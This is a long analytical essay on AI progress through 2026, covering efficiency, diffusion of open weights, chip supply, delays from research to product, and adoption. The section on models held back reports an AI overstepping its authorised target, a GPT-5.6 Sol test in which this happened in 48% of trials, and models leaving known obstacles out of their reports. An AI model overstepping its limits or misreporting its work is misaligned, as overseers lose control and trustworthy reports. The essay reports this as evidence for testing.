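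If the investment needed for a given performance falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget would have to wait ln *k*/ln *g* years to match the leader's current performance. The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues imply that *g* is about 4.5, so a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait about three years. If the leader's budget also grows 2.5× a year while the smaller one stays the same, the wait lengthens by about seven months each year.

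By this formula, a delay of only four months would mean that the leader spends less than 1.7 times as much as its followers. The real difference is probably much larger. As a rough indication, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Followers must therefore have other ways to catch up, which the formula leaves out. They can see which methods have worked, read published research and perhaps distil the leader's outputs. Leaders can also keep their best methods secret, which would lengthen the delay.

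When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training one themselves. They still have to pay to run it, but that costs much less than training it, so a capability that only a handful of companies could have created can spread to thousands.

Pilz and colleagues worry that dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons, will spread in the same way. A developer can stop selling access to a model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter such capabilities first and suggest building defences before others catch up. With open-weight models four months behind, there would be little time to do so, and in biology even a better model might not provide an adequate defence.

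### When demand outgrows supply

All these estimates of falling prices assume enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use a model at the going rate. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world could produce was growing 3–4× a year, while demand was growing about 10×. They concluded that a shortage was close or had already begun. Epoch AI labels their article informal commentary, and the two growth rates are hard to compare directly. But if supply grows 3.5× a year, demand grows 10×, and users currently take a third of the supply, demand would reach the limit in about a year.

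Demand can't keep growing faster than supply after that, since nobody can use tokens that no chip has produced. Providers have to raise prices, limit how much each customer can use or make people wait. All three favour large companies with long contracts over occasional users, and the free and cheapest services are the easiest to cut. Open weights protect users only partly, because a company that hosts an open-weight model has to rent the same scarce chips.

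Not all prices rose in the following months. Chip rental had already become more expensive by May, but in August OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the cuts to competition from cheaper Chinese models, when rising bills were leading companies to restrict their use of AI.

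A chip shortage and a price war can happen together because some models need much more computing than others. A provider short of chips can serve many more people with a small model than with a large one, so it has a reason to make the small one attractive and keep the large one expensive. Older capabilities will therefore probably keep getting cheaper, while the newest ones stay expensive for longer. People who run small models on their own computers would notice the shortage least, though they would still have to wait for each new capability to reach models that fit on one graphics card.

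## How long do research results take to reach products?

Three of the most important ideas behind today's language models took between two and five and a half years to get from a research paper to a major product. Trained models reach customers faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training, and GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship of November 2026, probably took no more than six. Released systems lag behind what laboratories have, but only by months in these cases. Published papers are an unreliable guide to the lag because companies often sell a model without explaining how they made it.

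### From a paper to a product

| Idea | Paper | Product | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | 28 months |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 months |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 32 months |

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Google at the time, so the company knew about the design from the start, but it didn't announce a transformer-based system for Search until 25 October 2019, when it began with English-language searches in the United States (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*).

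More than half of the 28 months passed before Google had a suitable model, BERT, a transformer published in late 2018 that works out a word's meaning from the words on both sides of it. Getting BERT into Search took roughly another year. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* mentions two reasons, hardware and testing. Some BERT models were too demanding for ordinary hardware, so Google used its specialised AI chips to serve search results for the first time. The cost of each answer matters a great deal because Google handles billions of searches a day, and it expected BERT to help with one in ten searches in American English.

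Google also tested whether the new results were more useful. When a Brazilian searched for information about a visa to visit the United States, the old system returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, and BERT fixed this. But for a search asking which state is south of Nebraska, BERT's top answer was a community called South Nebraska. Google launched it anyway, which was reasonable because people can ignore a bad search result.

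Learning from human preferences took much longer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to choose between pairs of short video clips, and used the choices to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. By January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was selling software developers access to language models trained on human preferences. Much of the delay was a wait for larger models, since no language model in 2017 could answer general questions well and GPT-3 was still three years away.

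Those last ten months had more to do with product design. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it had trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about a year earlier. ChatGPT added further training for conversation and a free web page where anyone could try it.

Chain-of-thought prompting reached some users almost at once. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that large language models solve more maths problems when the prompt includes worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Anybody with access to a large model could use the technique by changing the prompt. The 32 months in the table run from that result to OpenAI's release of a model that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to reason at length without such examples. OpenAI also had to be able to afford to generate much longer answers.

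All three intervals depend on which paper and which product we choose. If we measure from the BERT paper, the interval for Search falls from 28 months to about 12. If we measure to the models sold to developers, the interval for human preferences falls from 65 months to 55. People who wrote their own prompts could use chain-of-thought prompting with almost no delay. The table shows that a famous idea can take years to reach a mass-market product, but we can't infer a typical delay from it.

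### From a trained model to a release

The second delay is easier to define, but companies rarely publish the date they finished training a model. GPT-4 is the clearest case. For the other models, the available dates only set a limit on the delay.

| Model | Starting point | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | Gold-medal result, July 2025 | Still unreleased in February 2026 | More than 6 months |
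| GPT-6.2 Astra | Latest training data, 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | At most 6 months |
| OpenAI's research mathematics model | Navier–Stokes proof, 8 September 2026 | No date given by early October | More than 4 weeks |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model. That month, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts, and eventually more than 50 were looking for dangerous or unreliable behaviour. It ran its own tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

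Safety testing was only part of the work. OpenAI said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, which made it more factual, easier to direct and more likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other models to reduce false statements. On its internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding made-up facts on open-ended questions. The same post-training made the model both safer and more useful, so we can't divide the seven months between safety and product development.

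The GPT-4 that finished its main training in August 2022 wasn't the product customers got in March 2023. But OpenAI did have a much stronger model than the public knew about when it released ChatGPT, about three months after that training ended. Many people therefore formed their first impression of AI from a system whose successor already existed.

TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a third-party product listing, gives the model's knowledge cutoff (the date of the most recent information in its training data) as 18 May 2026. OpenAI can't have finished training before that date, so at most six months passed between the end of training and the release. The interval could be much shorter, especially if post-training continued into the autumn. The listing is also weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI would be.

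At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-month delay roughly corresponds to 7 points of capability, and a two-month delay to a little over 2. Seven points is close to the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026. If laboratories stopped making discoveries today, released models might still improve by about that much as companies finished and launched existing work. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the improvement comes from work done during the delay, as it did with GPT-4.

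### Models that companies held back in 2026

Companies restricted or withheld several of their most capable models in 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The reasons can differ greatly, as they did for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. The staging added very little delay, but OpenAI had earlier put off parts of the model's development for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company needed extra time to meet its safety standards for a model this capable.

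Customers could not use some of Astra's abilities even after its release. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. But the released version refuses to write even demonstration attacks, although it will help review and repair code. The lag between research and product can therefore be longer than a launch date suggests, because customers may not get everything the model can do.

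The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, never came out. In late September OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. Yet in an earlier test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in none of the trials, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48%. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, so developers have to test every release this way.

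These failures also matter more than a bad search result. A model that can operate a computer may do damage before its user notices, so a company has to make it more reliable before selling it. If developers keep giving models more freedom to act, testing could take longer even as the models improve.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

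The extra time didn't solve every problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. One of the two faults that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 was similar. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and adjusted what they refuse.

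After the wait, customers got a cheaper model as well as the new safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI says that the new model scores 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so if the mix of input and output is similar, the new model must use less than 42% as many tokens on this test.

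### The mathematics model

OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is the most striking example of a laboratory being ahead of its products. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion by proving that an initially smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 6 October it published another 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. It said it was working to release the model but gave no date.

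The cost of running the model doesn't obviously explain the delay. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the later results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. ChatGPT Pro is a service OpenAI already sells.

Three hours may understate the computing time needed for each success, though. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answers one of them, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. If the failed attempts took just as long and the three-hour average leaves them out, each success took about 32 hours of computing. That would still be little computing for an important theorem, but a lot for a customer who needs an answer to one particular problem. A research team can also publish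 only its successes, which isn't an option for a product that has to handle whatever its users ask.

An independent advisory group that OpenAI helped set up asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some mathematicians doubt that they can build on OpenAI's findings without the model that produced them. OpenAI replied that it needs to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and science to develop better research tools.

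Outsiders can check some of the work without the model. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. A valid Lean proof is good evidence that the theorem is true, if the formal statement matches the original problem, but it doesn't show how much computing or human help the proof took. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for individual problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland therefore thinks we should treat the claim that single agents solved problems from single prompts as unverified until others can repeat the results.

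### Have the delays become shorter?

These cases don't show that either delay has shortened. The two ideas from 2017 took 28 and 65 months to reach the products in the table, and the idea from 2022 took 32. The delay for trained models was seven months for GPT-4 and at most six for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may have fallen a lot or hardly at all. That comparison may also be unfair, because GPT-4 was a major new model and GPT-6.2 looks more like an update.

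The time between model releases doesn't show how long each model took to prepare. GPT-6 Astra came out a little under two months after GPT-5.6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, and GPT-6.2 came out 75 days after Astra. But a company that needs six months for every model can still release one every two months if it works on three at once.

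Recent ideas also tend to look faster than old ones, because the slow recent ones haven't become products yet. Suppose half of all successful ideas take two years to reach a product and the other half take six. By the end of 2026, all the successful ideas from 2018 have become products, after an average of four years. Only the faster half of the successful ideas from 2022 have done so, after two years, so the average delay appears to have halved even though it hasn't changed.

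Starting from famous products and looking for the papers behind them also leaves out every idea that failed or hasn't yet reached a product. We can learn from this method that five years is sometimes necessary, but not how likely a promising paper from 2026 is to become a product by 2031. To estimate that, someone would have to pick a large set of papers soon after publication, without knowing which would succeed, and follow them all for years. Even that study would miss the methods that companies never publish.

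### When the product comes first

Products normally lag behind a company's internal research, but they can come out before comparable research is published. OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it had trained o1-preview, so anyone relying on papers had to wait until DeepSeek published its own method with R1, four months after o1-preview went on sale.

OpenAI had already become more secretive with GPT-4, withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, and citing both competition and safety. By contrast, Google published the transformer design more than two years before using it in Search, and competitors were free to build on it.

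Secrecy can even make a measured delay negative. If a company discovers a method in January, sells a model that uses it in June and publishes a paper in December, the true delay from research to product is five months. An outsider who dates the research by the paper will conclude that the product came six months before the research.

Anyone arguing that existing research will bring the public further improvement therefore has to consider unreleased models and unpublished methods as well as papers. There is good evidence that companies have unreleased models, because GPT-4, the Olympiad model and the mathematics model all existed for weeks or months before customers could use them. Evidence about unpublished methods is necessarily poor. A company may have a large stock of them, or it may put each one into a product as soon as it works.

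Outsiders can usually see when a paper came out, and when a model went on sale and at what price. Sometimes they get a knowledge cutoff or a safety report. They seldom learn when training ended, how many models a company abandoned or when its own staff started using a new one. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI talked about it, and other companies may have shelved models without saying so.

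Internal use could matter more as models get better at AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and thezvi reports that OpenAI has been using it internally. If such a model helps its developer build the next one, the developer can benefit before anyone else has access, and outsiders can't tell from the launch date alone how long that head start was.

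## How much more can be drawn from models that already exist?

Developers and users can often get much better results from a finished model by changing how they use it. On some benchmarks, such changes have raised scores as much as training with many times more compute would have. Gains in everyday work have been smaller and slower to arrive, because people also have to learn the tools, check the results and reorganise their work.

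### Ways to get more from the same model

The simplest method is to change the prompt, for example by adding a few solved problems or asking the model to work step by step. A harness can also provide tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so the model can look up facts and do exact arithmetic. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task exceeds that limit, the harness has to summarise or discard some of it.

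Repeated attempts help when a model gets a problem right only some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 10% success rate would have an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 attempts. But real attempts are rarely independent. If the model always solves the same 10% of problems and always fails on the rest, 20 attempts are no better than one.

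Somebody or something also has to pick out the correct answer. A computer can run tests on a program, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a business plan.

Light further training, or fine-tuning, does change the weights, but it uses very little compute compared with pre-training. Developers have used it to teach models to operate a browser or follow instructions. (Reasoning training began as a small addition of this kind and then grew much larger.)

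### What the early techniques were worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many of these techniques by estimating each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the tools gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20× on those questions.

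| Technique | Gain on the benchmark tested | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26× | none | 5–50× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9× | none | 10× |
| Calculator, search and other tools | over 20× | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Web browser | over 13× | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
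| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900× | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques gave gains of more than 5×, and some more than 20×, but these gains often applied only to particular tasks. Training to follow instructions gave the largest gain in the table on tests of that skill, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They didn't know how large the gain would be if the techniques were combined.

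The figures are now mostly of historical interest because chatbots already follow instructions, search the web and reason step by step by default. We can't add the gains from these techniques to what current models do.

Some techniques are also limited by the compute they need for each answer. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute and that choosing the best of 100 answers gives the same improvement as multiplying training compute by 26. Getting that improvement from training would take 2,600 units. By the Chinchilla rule, the resulting model would be about five times as large and would need about five times as much compute per answer, while choosing among 100 answers would need 200 times as much. Choosing among answers would then save compute only if ordinary use of the original model would take less than about 13 units over its lifetime. Leading developers spend more on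 running their models than on training them, so they might use this technique for a few hard problems but not for every customer's question.

### One model, two harnesses

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's organisers tested it with two harnesses and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

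| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Every run used the same model, Astra, but the harnesses differed in what they kept in memory. The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote down. The Provider Adapter also kept the model's private reasoning between requests, so Astra didn't have to work out the game again at every move. When the history became too long, the adapter condensed it. At the maximum setting, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third.

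OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the finding more credible.

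The new model also mattered a great deal. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Better memory should help with many long tasks besides puzzle games. However, OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex, so their users already have this benefit. The remaining gain is for developers who build their own harnesses and leave the settings off. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work, so near-perfect scores there don't imply similar results elsewhere.

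### Twenty-nine attempts at each puzzle

Outsiders can also improve on what the leading companies' models do alone. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that its author, an independent researcher, built from three existing models. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier benchmark from the same organisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

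Land's system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Some treat the grids as text, some as pictures, and some involve writing a program that transforms one grid into the other. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts with their reasoning and choose the two most promising answers. In the official test, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90, so Land gained 20 percentage points for about 20 times the cost. Failed requests to OpenAI's service probably inflated the bill, since his own run on the public puzzles cost half as much.

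That public run also suggests where the gain came from. It covered 167 test grids, and at least one attempt was correct for 144 of them. Choosing the most common answers would have solved 120. The judges solved seven more by recognising a correct answer that most attempts had missed, and another by combining parts of several wrong answers, for a total of 128. They passed over a correct answer on 17 grids, so better checking could have added more than twice as many solutions as the judges did, without any new attempts.

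The system does work on puzzles that Land hadn't used to design it. It scored 94.5% on the official test for the easier ARC-AGI-1, at $11.40 per puzzle. But those puzzles have the same format, and Land had tuned the system to that format. Changing how he wrote the grids as text could alone make a difference of about 10%, and slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. A law firm could borrow the general idea of varied attempts and careful judging, but it would have to work out similar details for its own documents.

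Land expects the advantage to shrink as models improve. Models released after he submitted the system in December 2025 had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. An elaborate harness may therefore achieve earlier, and at greater expense, what the next model can do by itself. If so, adding the full gain from today's harnesses to the gain expected from future models would count some of the same improvement twice.

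### How many firms use AI?

Most American firms still don't report using AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17–20% of firms reported using it in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20–23% expected to use it within six months. Poleg's chart of newer Census data, in *Data Dashboard*, shows that by August the share ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. The overall share was therefore probably at least a fifth, roughly as firms had expected.

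These figures aren't comparable with most earlier ones. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its advertising could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of the apparent jump at the end of 2025 therefore comes from the change in wording.

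Counting firms also gives a tiny business the same weight as a huge one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, but at 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The higher figure isn't the share of workers who used AI, because all 10,000 employees of a large firm are counted even if only one department uses it.

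Individual workers have often adopted AI faster than their employers. In another survey, about 41% of people were using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Some of them presumably worked at firms that reported no use, perhaps because managers didn't know about it.

### More code, but few more releases

Programming is the best place to look for the effects of wide adoption, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports on early field experiments with 4,867 programmers at several companies, in which a random selection got an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the standard error was 10 percentage points. Tools that can write and edit whole programs have since produced much larger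 increases in activity.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target.

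Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised it by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer collections of code, but the gain in older ones was 12% and could have been due to chance.

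The extra code had to go through review, and the number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review expanded to cover 84%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some reassurance about quality, but this measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

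Human review has come under similar pressure elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Changes with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to receive human review than other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people. For a group that the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

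In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured releases of finished software by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. He and colleagues didn't measure releases at the company they studied. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting all the types of tool raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

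The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, because those tools can't release software directly. Excluding those tools, commits rose by 140%, which is a better figure to compare with the 30%, though the gap is still very large.

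Demirer and colleagues explain it by bottlenecks. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights for the two inputs, is

output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the amount of code written and *h* is human work on reviewing, testing and releasing it. Both start at 1. If *x* rises to 2.4 and *h* stays the same, output rises by 23%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. If people also became 50% more productive at the later stages, that ceiling would rise to 89%. By this reasoning, better tools for testing and review would now help much more than faster code writing.

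Releasing more software doesn't necessarily mean that people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four large online marketplaces they studied, but total use of new applications in the first three months after release hadn't increased in any of them. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could be where AI has helped most.

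### Electric motors and office computers

Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise output after they became available. The economic historian Paul David described the case of electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The bigger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In the early 1920s, about four decades after the first central power stations opened, electricity drove only a little over half of the machinery in American factories.

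Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured delays more broadly in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), across 15 technologies and 166 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. This is the delay before a country starts using a technology, not before most of its firms do. By the first measure, chatbots spread extraordinarily fast. ChatGPT went from a million users in 2022 to more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026).

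Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless expect AI to change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it for much of one's work. Hundreds of millions of people can try AI on a website within months, but a hospital needs longer to redesign its procedures.

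The evidence from programming supports part of their argument. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely changed when the target was announced, then grew as developers gained experience and the company rebuilt its review process. He and colleagues compare this with office computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised work and trained people. But output per developer doubled within ten months rather than decades. Software companies don't need new buildings to use AI, and most other employers are less prepared, so typical delays probably lie between these extremes.

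### Is there a large capability overhang?

OpenAI has argued since January 2026 that the world is making poor use of existing models, but it has described the gap in different ways. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the capability overhang as the difference between what AI can do and the value that people get from it. The company's report from the same month compares what AI can do with how typical users use it. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) describes a gap between people who take advantage of AI and everybody else. Closing the gaps in use would not necessarily close the gap in value, because everyone could use AI heavily to produce applications that nobody wanted.

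OpenAI's main evidence comes from ChatGPT Plus, its standard paid plan. A subscriber at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, because they send more messages and each message uses almost three times as many tokens. OpenAI calls this an imperfect proxy. We can't use it to measure how much ability goes to waste, because a scientist and someone planning a holiday have different needs, and the holiday planner may already be getting everything they want. OpenAI also earns money when people use its models more, so it has a reason to describe light use as a problem.

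The report's figures on unused features are more persuasive. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, although their employers had already paid for these features. Some of these people would probably benefit from trying them, but most users had tried each feature at least once.

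Fortune reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blames the gap on the relatively shallow way most people and companies use AI. But unreliable models would leave the same gap. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. An employer who declines to use it may understand its abilities well. A harness that caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes would raise the success rate to 90%, so part of this problem may be solvable with existing models. The rest would require better models, and calling that part unused ability would be misleading.

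Firms may also lack what they need to make AI valuable, such as enough reviewers, well-organised data or staff who know when to trust an answer. This could explain the small gain in older code at the company He and colleagues studied, if its developers hadn't adapted their old systems and habits to AI. But the models could equally have been less reliable on old code, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the output figures alone.

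The timing of the gains roughly separates the ability that people could use at once from the rest. In He and colleagues' main estimate, starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the 1.46-fold gain came with accumulated use. By the logarithm rule, the immediate jump accounts for 29% of the total. The other 71% took months, during which developers gained experience and the company changed its procedures. Better models also came out during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't isolate the new models' effect.

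A company could test the claim more directly by keeping some teams on one model for a year while training the staff and improving their harness and review process. If the teams' output kept rising, the model must have had ability they weren't using at the start. If it levelled off while teams with newer models continued to improve, the older model's limits would be the more likely explanation.

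## What do these trends suggest for the next few years?

Computing power and algorithmic efficiency will probably keep growing quickly until about 2028. After that, the leading developers will find it much harder to add computing power as fast as they do now, and progress could slow by a quarter to a half unless better methods make up the difference. Forecasters disagree mostly about whether AI systems that do AI research can develop those methods.

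### A forecast from 2022

In *AI and Compute* (2022), CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow and might already be slowing. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, an increase of about 5.3× a year. CSET argued that this pace couldn't last because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models created data bottlenecks between processors. It expected developers to rely more on efficient hardware and algorithms, and on models built for particular applications, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold.

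Growth in training compute has slowed only a little. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about 4.2× a year since 2018. Developers have paid the high cost, and there is no sign that utilisation fell as they connected more chips. The leading systems are still general-purpose models. CSET was more accurate about efficiency, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute, though OpenAI's total spending on computing kept rising.

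CSET described real obstacles but underestimated how much companies would spend to overcome them. Anyone who predicts a slowdown today has to make a similar guess about spending.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Many current forecasts use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation non-profit METR. METR tests models on software and research tasks that skilled people have also done, so it knows how long each task takes a human. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

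In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists the rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The speed of this rise depends on the period and on which tasks METR chooses.

| Period | Tasks | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original set | about 7 months |
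| 2019–2025 | Updated set | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original set | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Updated set | 131 days |

In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks to its test set and removed faulty ones. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so progress across the same models now appears faster.

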